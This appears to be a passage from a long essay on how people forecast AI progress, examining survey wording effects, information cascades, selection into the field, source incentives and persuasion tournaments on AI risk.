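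It does seem to have affected some recent AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions along with other people's. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. One of his mistakes, he writes, was failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. (A test score can't double for long, of course, because it stops at 100%.)

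### Expecting things to stay as they are

Most months are much like the month before, so a forecaster who predicts no change will often be right. For AI, though, "no change" can mean either that abilities stay where they are or that they keep improving at the usual speed. Progress sped up in 2024, so by early 2025 a forecaster could extend either the old trend or the new, faster one. Todd often guessed halfway between the two, but AI followed the new trend.

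Members of the public generally expected less AI progress than experts did in a forecasting panel described in *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has made regular AI forecasts since June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who did well in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would have all but solved the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030.

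Some of these errors may not come from bias, since it was reasonable in 2025 to wonder whether a recent burst of progress would last. Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

People may find it especially hard to imagine change in their own lives. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic what they expected AI to be able to do by 2030. Among the adults, 39% expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make such a discovery, and more than half expected it to be able to do most of their own work.

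A roofer can consistently believe that AI will discover a new drug and that it won't fix roofs, so the gap between the 39% and the 5% is not necessarily a failure to apply a general belief to oneself. Psychological distance, the sense that an event is remote from one's own life, may still contribute. Workers also know the awkward parts of their own jobs better than others do. Many of Anthropic's staff do work that AI is already good at, and they have a stake in the answer, so their higher figures are not simply a correction of everyone else's.

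### "That's science fiction"

A familiar objection to superintelligence is that it sounds like science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people ignored the subject or dismissed it for this reason, so they surveyed experts. Many of the experts took the idea seriously, though they could be wrong. The median respondent gave a one in two chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance that it would be developed by 2075.

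Resemblance to fiction would count against a forecast if false forecasts resembled fiction more often than true ones. For AI, the difference is probably small or nonexistent. Writers have imagined thinking machines as servants, tyrants, lovers and children for more than a century, so almost any account of machines that match people will resemble one of these stories, whether or not it comes true. If nine in ten true accounts and nine in ten false ones resemble fiction, noticing the resemblance should not change a reader's estimate of the forecast's likelihood.

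The objection is stronger when it targets individual steps in a forecast. Novelists choose events to create conflict and reach an ending, so a reader can reasonably suspect a step whose only support is that it makes a good plot, such as a machine announcing its rebellion in a speech. This is not a reason to doubt a measured trend in the same document.

### The record of failed predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the field began, and they have been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If people in 1965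 and 1995 were equally sure that the machines were 20 years off, a reader in 2012 had good reason to doubt the same prediction.

The record of failed predictions of human-level AI is weaker evidence about AI than about the people predicting it. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have been wrong. In 1990, the list of expired predictions would have looked the same whether human-level AI was coming in 2027, in 2200 or never. The list does show that confident experts could be badly wrong, and that their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

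Predictions about narrower achievements are more informative, since some of them can succeed. Two recent tallies of such predictions seem to contradict each other. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The missed predictions were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one that succeeded was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd looked at forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little.

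The website and Todd chose different predictions. The website collects what it calls the loudest ones, and people get attention by being bold. Todd mostly used surveys in which hundreds of people answered the same questions, whether or not they had anything dramatic to say. By his account, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Most of the leaders' predictions count as failures if they are scored on exact dates, but as close if the question is whether AI is moving faster than most people thought. Todd's collection is also heavy on test scores and revenue, where progress has been quick, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

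The largest miss Todd reports is in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. The claim that AI can only recombine what people already know, a common objection two years ago, is no longer a good reason to reject a forecast.

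### How rare are economic jumps?

Forecasts of transformative AI often include economic growth far outside ordinary experience. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the American economy to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, output grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five workers in such jobs is unemployed.

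Official annual figures for the United States begin in 1929. Since then the economy has grown by 15% or more only in 1941, 1942 and 1943, when the country was putting idle workers and factories to use for war. That leaves about 90 years without such growth. A simple rule for turning a run of failures into a probability, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years after *n* years without any:

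*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

For four more years after 90, this gives 4 ÷ 95, or about 4%. A reader who starts from that figure will find the extreme path implausible before hearing anything about AI, and is right to start near it.

The figure depends on the choice of comparison. None of those 90 years had a machine that could do general mental work, so they are weak evidence about what such a machine would do. The economist Robin Hanson looks at a much longer period, in which world output doubled roughly once in a thousand years under farming and once in about 15 years under industry. On that view, growth has sped up enormously before and might again. But there have been only one or two such changes, each took several generations, and the ancient figures are rough guesses. The longer record makes another jump easier to take seriously but gives little reason to expect one by 2030.

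AI's abilities could also improve a great deal without any sudden jump. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found that gains were spread broadly, with little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI goes abruptly from failing to succeeding on one narrow set of tasks after another. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% by the summer of 2025.

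Steady progress will reassure readers who dislike stories of overnight transformation only up to a point, because it can still reach a level that would have seemed absurd at the start. Extending the same trend, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, where success means minimally sufficient quality. A firm that needs a contract to be right every time would still need someone to check the work of a system that is right nine times in ten.

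### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the most developed sceptical account, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Central to their argument is the gap between what AI can do and what organisations can use. They distinguish inventing new methods from turning them into products, and both from the slow changes in how people and institutions work. A laboratory can speed up invention but may have little influence over the other two.

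Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. Early factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones where mistakes can kill someone, because regulators and managers in those settings have to be satisfied before anyone relies on it.

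So far the broad economy fits this account. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of American work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Revenue has grown much faster. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The precedent of electric motors may exaggerate the delay, because motors needed new buildings, whereas AI reaches people through computers they already own.

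A more serious reply is that AI companies may not have to wait for other industries, because they can use AI in their own research without needing approval from a hospital or a regulator. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a case of this kind in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

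METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the company's former pace. At the low end, AI would be speeding up research by only about a quarter, far from a runaway process. At the high end, it would be more than doubling the speed. The estimate is a reason to take the feedback loop seriously, but it is a weak basis for predicting a particular year.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even with a very fast research loop, because hospitals and courts would still take time to change. Their claim about the limits of AI's abilities is weaker. They argue that there are relatively few real mental tasks in which AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess. Research mathematics now looks like another such task, and it is much broader than chess.

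Some AI researchers also doubt that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, though with only 25 interviews this difference is no more than suggestive. The Forecasting Research Institute's much larger panel showed no clear difference between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the industry.

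### Every task or every occupation

How implausible a date seems also depends on exactly what the forecaster was asked. The longest-running source of dates from experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

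Some respondents said when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others said when they expected "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
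|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the previous wave, reports the same kind of gap, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

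The gap is odd because an occupation is made of tasks. A machine that can do every task can do everything a nurse or a judge does, so the second date should be barely later than the first, if at all. Because different people answered the two questions, no single researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views on average.

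The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know the cause, though they have suggested several. The question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the one about occupations did not. People may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations. They may also have thought the occupation question required employers to actually use the machines, when it asks only whether the machines could be built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misreads the question this way, describing it as requiring economic deployment as well as ability.

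Another possible cause is that people answered questions about several particular occupations before the one about "all occupations". In the medical studies, naming more diagnoses raised their total probability. Naming occupations may instead have lowered the probability people gave, because one job that isn't automated makes "all" false, and each job a person pictures is another possible exception. In the multiple-stage fallacy, a critic likewise makes a forecast seem less likely by splitting it into steps that must all happen.

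Readers can therefore accurately cite the AI Impacts survey for either 2042 or 2098, but both dates need some caution. About 10% of the people contacted replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less. The respondents also answered two years ago, when they expected AI to solve the great mathematics problems in the 2050s.

### A year or a probability

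AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer in its surveys. Some respondents name the year by which an event has, say, a 50% chance of happening, while others give the chance that it will have happened by a certain year. Both answers describe the same probability curve, but in the earlier surveys, respondents who gave probabilities tended to produce later forecasts.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, using two forms of question about when an AI system will first have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, the median researcher said 2100. Asked for the chance by 2100, the median researcher said 70%. The public's answers were further apart, with a 90% chance by 2075 on the first form but only 60% by 2100 on the second.

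The survey's two question forms, one asking for the chance of an AI milestone by a given year and the other for the year by which it reaches a given chance, produced different answers partly because some people doubt the milestone will ever be reached. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it never will be can answer "70%" when asked about the distant future, but there is no year by which their probability reaches 90%. The survey did not let people who were asked for years answer "never", so those with such doubts had to invent a date. The two forms agreed better about the nearer future. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the forms in the year at which the chance reached 50%.

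The year by which experts give AGI a 90% chance of arriving therefore deserves more suspicion than the year by which they give it a 50% chance, particularly if they could not answer "never."

### What did the 23% mean?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel prompted a dispute over wording in November 2025. The institute had described three futures for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid future a 23% chance.

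A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made two objections. First, the question was about which scenario would best match reality, and a future can be closer to "rapid" than to the others without containing everything in the description. Second, the panel had predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The reader compared this with an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

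The institute had a reason to ask in this way. Nobody can measure objectively whether the world of 2030 is "rapid", but the institute can count its panellists' votes and score everyone's predictions against them. In some cases the two numbers even coincide. Take two invented experts who both answer 23%:

- Ana thinks there is a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise none will.
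- Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

Ana answers with a probability, while Ben rules out the rapid future. The reported average can't show how many experts answered like Ana and how many like Ben.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. It now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate, but hardly anyone will remember it exactly.

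Scenarios that bundle several achievements together are also hard to judge. By late 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, and a panellist could reasonably be unsure whether a world with such results but no prize-winning AI novels is closer to "rapid" progress or to something slower. Later work has used similar scenarios. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, 69 economists in a study by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities gave a 47% probability to moderate progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress. A reader would need to see both questions before comparing that 14% with the panel's 23%.

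### What Swedes expected

Surveys of the public usually ask simpler questions. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. For each of six developments, people said whether AI would or would not lead to it:

| Development | Expect it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
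| A major rise in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as people | 28.4% |

Those who said yes tended to expect the medical breakthroughs within six to ten years, but thought machines that can do every job were more than 20 years away.

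The 28.4% is the share of respondents who said yes, so it can't be read as a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of such machines would have to answer no, and if every Swede thought that, the share would have been 0%.

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job, which is strange if superintelligence includes ordinary human ability. The phrase "all types of jobs" may have made people think of one job that a machine could never do, as "every occupation" perhaps did for the researchers. Or people may have found uncontrollable superintelligence easier to accept because they had seen it in films. If so, a resemblance to science fiction can make a forecast seem either more or less plausible, though Fors Connolly and colleagues did not test this.

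The Swedish respondents fell into three groups by their pattern of answers. The largest, about 47%, expected the benefits and few of the harms. Another 42% mostly expected medical progress together with unemployment, damage to democracy and machines getting out of control. Only 11% doubted nearly all of the benefits and harms. People with more education, or who rated their own knowledge of AI as good, were more likely to be in the optimistic group than among the doubters. Many of the Swedes who rejected human-level AI therefore still expected AI to change their society a great deal.

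## How do sources, communities and interests affect belief in a timeline?

Few readers can check a forecast of AI progress for themselves. For example, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimating how much the company has sped up, and their estimate persuaded Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one of its founders said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. So even a specialist outside the company has to decide how far to trust METR.

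Everyone else has to make that kind of decision about nearly every step of the argument. People do the same when they drive over a bridge or take a prescribed drug. This usually works because bad engineers and bad drugs get found out, but a bad forecast about 2035 can go uncorrected for years.

### Credentials and track records

Credentials are the easiest thing to check about a source. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how often highly credentialed analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. In AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, but they have long disagreed in public about how dangerous advanced AI will be, so a reader can't choose between them by credentials. A timeline also involves more than one field, and someone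 who knows how AI models learn may have no special knowledge of how governments will react to them.

A record of past forecasts is more useful, provided the reader knows how much one result should count. Suppose a bold forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers will arrive in 2027, and a cautious one gives 10%. They therefore give 40% and 90% chances that it won't arrive that year. If it doesn't, a reader who had trusted them equally should give the cautious forecaster about 69% of the weight and the bold one 31%. If it does, the bold forecaster should get about 86%.

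Forecasters who made bold predictions for 2027 would lose some credibility if the year were quiet. In *AI #194*, the blogger Zvi, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, expects some people to treat such a year as discrediting everyone who gave warning. He compares the credibility these forecasters should lose to what Nate Silver should have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance, while others put Clinton's chances at 99%.

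### How five forecasters can agree on weak evidence

People often base their views partly on what others have concluded. An information cascade begins when these earlier conclusions outweigh any evidence a newcomer has, so the newcomer repeats them whatever that evidence suggests.

Suppose five forecasters announce in turn whether AGI will come "soon" or "late". At first, they all consider the two equally likely. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the cases for "soon" and "late" are equally strong, a forecaster goes with their own evidence.

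| Forecaster | Own evidence | Verdicts already heard | Chance of "soon", given what they know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soon | None | 70% | Soon |
| 2 | Soon | 1 soon | 84% | Soon |
| 3 | Late | 2 soon | 70% | Soon |
| 4 | Late | 3 soon | 70% | Soon |
| 5 | Late | 4 soon | 70% | Soon |

The third forecaster has evidence for "late" but says "soon", because the first two evidently both had evidence for "soon", and two pieces outweigh one. The third forecaster would have said "soon" in any case, so that verdict and the later ones add no new information. Nobody has reasoned badly, but three of the five pieces of evidence favour "late", and anyone who saw all five would put the chance of "soon" at 30%. A newspaper reader who thought the five verdicts were independent would put it at nearly 99%.

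If AGI is really coming late, the first two forecasters will both be misled 9% of the time and both be right 49% of the time. The rest of the time, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. In a long line of forecasters, the chance that everyone settles on the wrong answer is therefore 9 ÷ (9 + 49), or about 16%. If 21 forecasters pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. If AGI is really coming soon, a mistaken cascade towards "late" is just as likely.

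The forecasters go wrong because they give only one-word verdicts. If they gave probabilities, the second would say 84% and the third 70%, and the fourth would infer from the drop that the third had evidence for "late". The fourth would then say 50% and the fifth 30%, which is the right answer. Serious AI forecasters usually publish probabilities and reasons, so a pure cascade is less likely among them than among people who hear only that "experts now say 2027".

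Forecasters can also change their timelines together because they have read the same thing. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people re-evaluating their timelines after METR's report. The most alarmed people Mother Jones quotes include Kokotajlo, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is married to Christiano. If METR's estimate is badly off, forecasts that rest on it will all be off in the same direction, so the estimate is only one piece of evidence, however many people repeat it.

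But they did not all draw the same conclusion from it. Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI researchers in 2027, while Zvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people have overreacted. He also thinks much of the shift in expectations came late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

### Who joins the field

Most people who study AI timelines full-time chose to, and that alone can produce a majority who expect AGI soon. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer scientists, 100 expect AGI within ten years. The subject seems urgent to them, so 30 take up work on it, compared with 18 of the other 900. The new field has 48 members, and 63% of them expect AGI within ten years, although nobody has changed their mind.

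The same 63% could come from learning, if 48 people with no opinion took up the subject and 30 of them were convinced by what they found. A survey of the field can't distinguish the two cases unless respondents are also asked what they believed before they joined. Another approach is to survey people who never chose the subject, as AI Impacts tries to do by polling AI researchers in general.

Selection also affects which arguments get developed. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere wrote in January 2023 that a small, clever community had spent years building the case that AGI is coming and dangerous, while no community had put comparable effort into the case against. Someone who finds the idea absurd works on something else. Sempere quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, that compares the result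 to religious debate, where full-time Christian apologists far outnumber full-time opponents of Christianity, so a fair-minded newcomer will tend to find the apologists' answers better prepared.

The same discussion includes a good counterexample, in which defenders of evolution have compiled equally thorough answers to creationists, and evolution is true. A lopsided debate shows that one side has put in more effort, but that is only loosely related to who is right.

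Sempere also found it suspicious that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety groups are based, tend to become more worried about AI. He argues that taking people out of their usual surroundings makes them more receptive to false beliefs as well as true ones. That is a fair warning, but people who move there also meet the engineers who build the systems, and some were already inclined to worry about AI before they moved. To judge whether the newcomers had good reason to change their estimates, an outsider would need to know what they learned as well as how the estimates changed.

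### Eli Lifland's changes of mind

Lifland, the first author of the November update, has published his own timeline forecasts and his reasons for them, including some unflattering ones. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was 2060. He was then discounting what people interested in AI and AI safety said, on the rule of thumb that they were biased towards short timelines or selected for holding them.

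By July 2022 his median was about 2050, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. In January 2024 he reported 2038 for AGI. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably because of rapid progress such as GPT-4. By mid-2024 he had moved to 2035. He has forgotten the reasons for that change too, but thinks it came at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

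His estimate moved 25 years, from 2060 to 2035, and he can tie ten of those years to a clear failure of prediction. He half-remembers the reason for another 12, and attributes only the last three partly to the people around him. The comparison is rough, because transformative AI and AGI are not quite the same thing. Social influence may have played a larger part in the changes he can't reconstruct. It may also have been a good influence, since people with short timelines presumably gave him arguments and data over lunch. He does not say how much he learned from them and how much he simply got used to their numbers, and he may have no way of knowing.

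Lifland's old rule of thumb was sensible, but it is easy to apply too strongly. If a crowd believes in short timelines only because of who joined it, its opinion is not evidence, and a reader should set it aside. The crowd's preference for an early date is no reason to choose a later one. Since 2024, Lifland's median has moved in both directions as he revised his models and saw new results.

### Numbers that sound respectable

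People also adjust what they say to suit their listeners. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% might say 50% among colleagues who all say 70%, and 10% on a panel of economists who say 3%. Each audience will then think that a well-informed outsider roughly agrees with them.

Sempere describes social pressure among people worried about AI. When someone multiplied the probabilities of several steps and got a low risk of disaster, his circle expected him to accept that the method was biased. He preferred to give some weight to the possibility that every step really is necessary. Zvi describes pressure in the opposite direction, saying that some people are already preparing to call the 2027 forecasters discredited, partly to scare others away from making such warnings.

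Forecasters may also place their timelines relative to those of well-known people before working out what they think. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first put his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After examining his numbers more closely, he wrote that this wasn't very accurate, that he was close to Lifland on two of the milestones, and that his views were not very stable.

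The format of a question can change which answers sound reasonable. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One reader suggested that 0.1% feels low while the equivalent "one in a thousand" feels high. Specialists who had already settled on a figure are probably less affected, but the institute had not tested them.

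### What sociologists say about expectations

Sociologists have studied promises about new technology for decades, mostly without asking whether the promises are true. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown, Konrad and Van Lente describe how a shared belief that a technology is coming attracts money, justifies projects and helps each laboratory predict what its rivals will do. Promises tend to be most ambitious early, when people are competing for support, and disappointment often follows.

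Borup and colleagues also draw on Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, which found that the people closest to the work were less certain of it than people slightly further away, who relied on the results without seeing the difficulties. This might explain why an investor is surer about a date for AGI than an engineer is. But the pattern fits AI imperfectly, because Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the American public does.

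Jens Beckert's *Imagined Futures* (2016) explains why investors need such stories. Nobody can calculate the return on a technology that doesn't exist yet, so investors picture a future and act as if it will happen. Beckert calls these pictures "fictional expectations" because they describe something not yet real, not because they are false. A company may build a data centre largely because it expects chipmakers, power companies and customers to share its picture. A story can therefore coordinate a whole industry for a while, and may even help bring about the future it describes.

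In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compares popular books by roboticists and futurists with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. He finds in both a dissatisfaction with the present world, confidence that a new one is near, and the promise of new bodies for the people who will live in it. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. Geraci argues that these promises also win prestige and funding for the field. The comparison helps to explain why some people find forecasts of superintelligence thrilling and others feel they have heard such promises before.

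The comparison with prophecy fits some forecasts better than others. *AI 2027* has a near date and a choice between ruin and rescue, but its authors gave probabilities and revised their dates, moving them later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Believers in a failed prophecy also choose new dates, so revision alone doesn't distinguish a forecast from a prophecy. A better test is whether the forecaster said beforehand what evidence would change the date, and whether that evidence could have moved it earlier or later.

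None of these accounts can show that a forecast is wrong. Suppose a man believes a bridge is unsafe because his family, who own the ferry, have always said so. He would believe it whether or not it was true, so his opinion is not evidence about the bridge. But the bridge may still be unsafe, and the only way to find out is to inspect it.

### Who gains from a story?

Almost everyone who talks about AI timelines in public has something to gain from being believed, and most of them could gain from either answer:

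| Group | Possible gain if people expect rapid progress | Possible gain if people expect slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investment and recruits | Lighter regulation |
| Safety groups | Donations and political attention | More time to do their research |
| Critics of AI forecasts | A prominent claim to argue against | Readers and a reputation for good sense |
| Investors | Higher prices for AI shares they own | Lower prices for shares they have bet against |

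Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI may have "at least one eye on marketing". Industry leaders are far more optimistic about AI progress than experts and the public, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel results. Leaders also see their own labs' unreleased systems, so inside knowledge may explain part of the difference.

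Independence is also a problem for the people who check the companies. METR can study Anthropic only with its permission, and Anthropic has offered six METR staff access much like an employee's. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt whether a group in that position can act as a check on the company. Safety groups face attacks on their motives too. In *AI #189*, Zvi complained in October 2026 that opponents were attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the field. Zvi is a partisan in this dispute, but attacking a group's motives doesn't refute its arguments.

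A reader can take a speaker's interests into account and still learn from what they say. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. A chief executive raising money would say "AGI is close" 95% of the time if AGI will arrive by then, and 80% of the time if it won't, so hearing the claim should raise the reader's estimate only to about 34%. An engineer with nothing to gain might say it 70% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it isn't, so the same claim from the engineer should raise the estimate to 60%. By this reasoning, the executive's most informative statement would be that AGI is further off than investors think.

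An interested party's motives are a reason to discount claims it makes without evidence. Those motives matter much less when it publishes data that others can check, which is why the redactions in METR's report are unfortunate.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI, with good arguments and prize money, which ought to reduce their disagreement if communities and interests explained all of it. Both exercises were mainly about the risk of disaster, but the two sides' expectations about the speed of change came up repeatedly.

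The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion designed to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and get both groups to converge on good predictions.

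These were the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the figures for AI in the specialists' column come from AI specialists:

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

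Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same assumptions and all know one another's probabilities. Real people start from different assumptions and may not trust one another to be rational, so their disagreements can persist.

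Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially about distant dates, where no result would come in to show they were wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, an easy mistake for someone whose friends mostly share their fears.

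Participants have offered more ordinary explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss complicated subjects and wanted video calls. Another remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Selection also played a part. A commenter reports that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

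### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute's follow-up dealt with many of those complaints. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which involved 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

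The sceptics questioned outside experts and read a series of essays making the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
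|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median date when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, and argument explains only part of that. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

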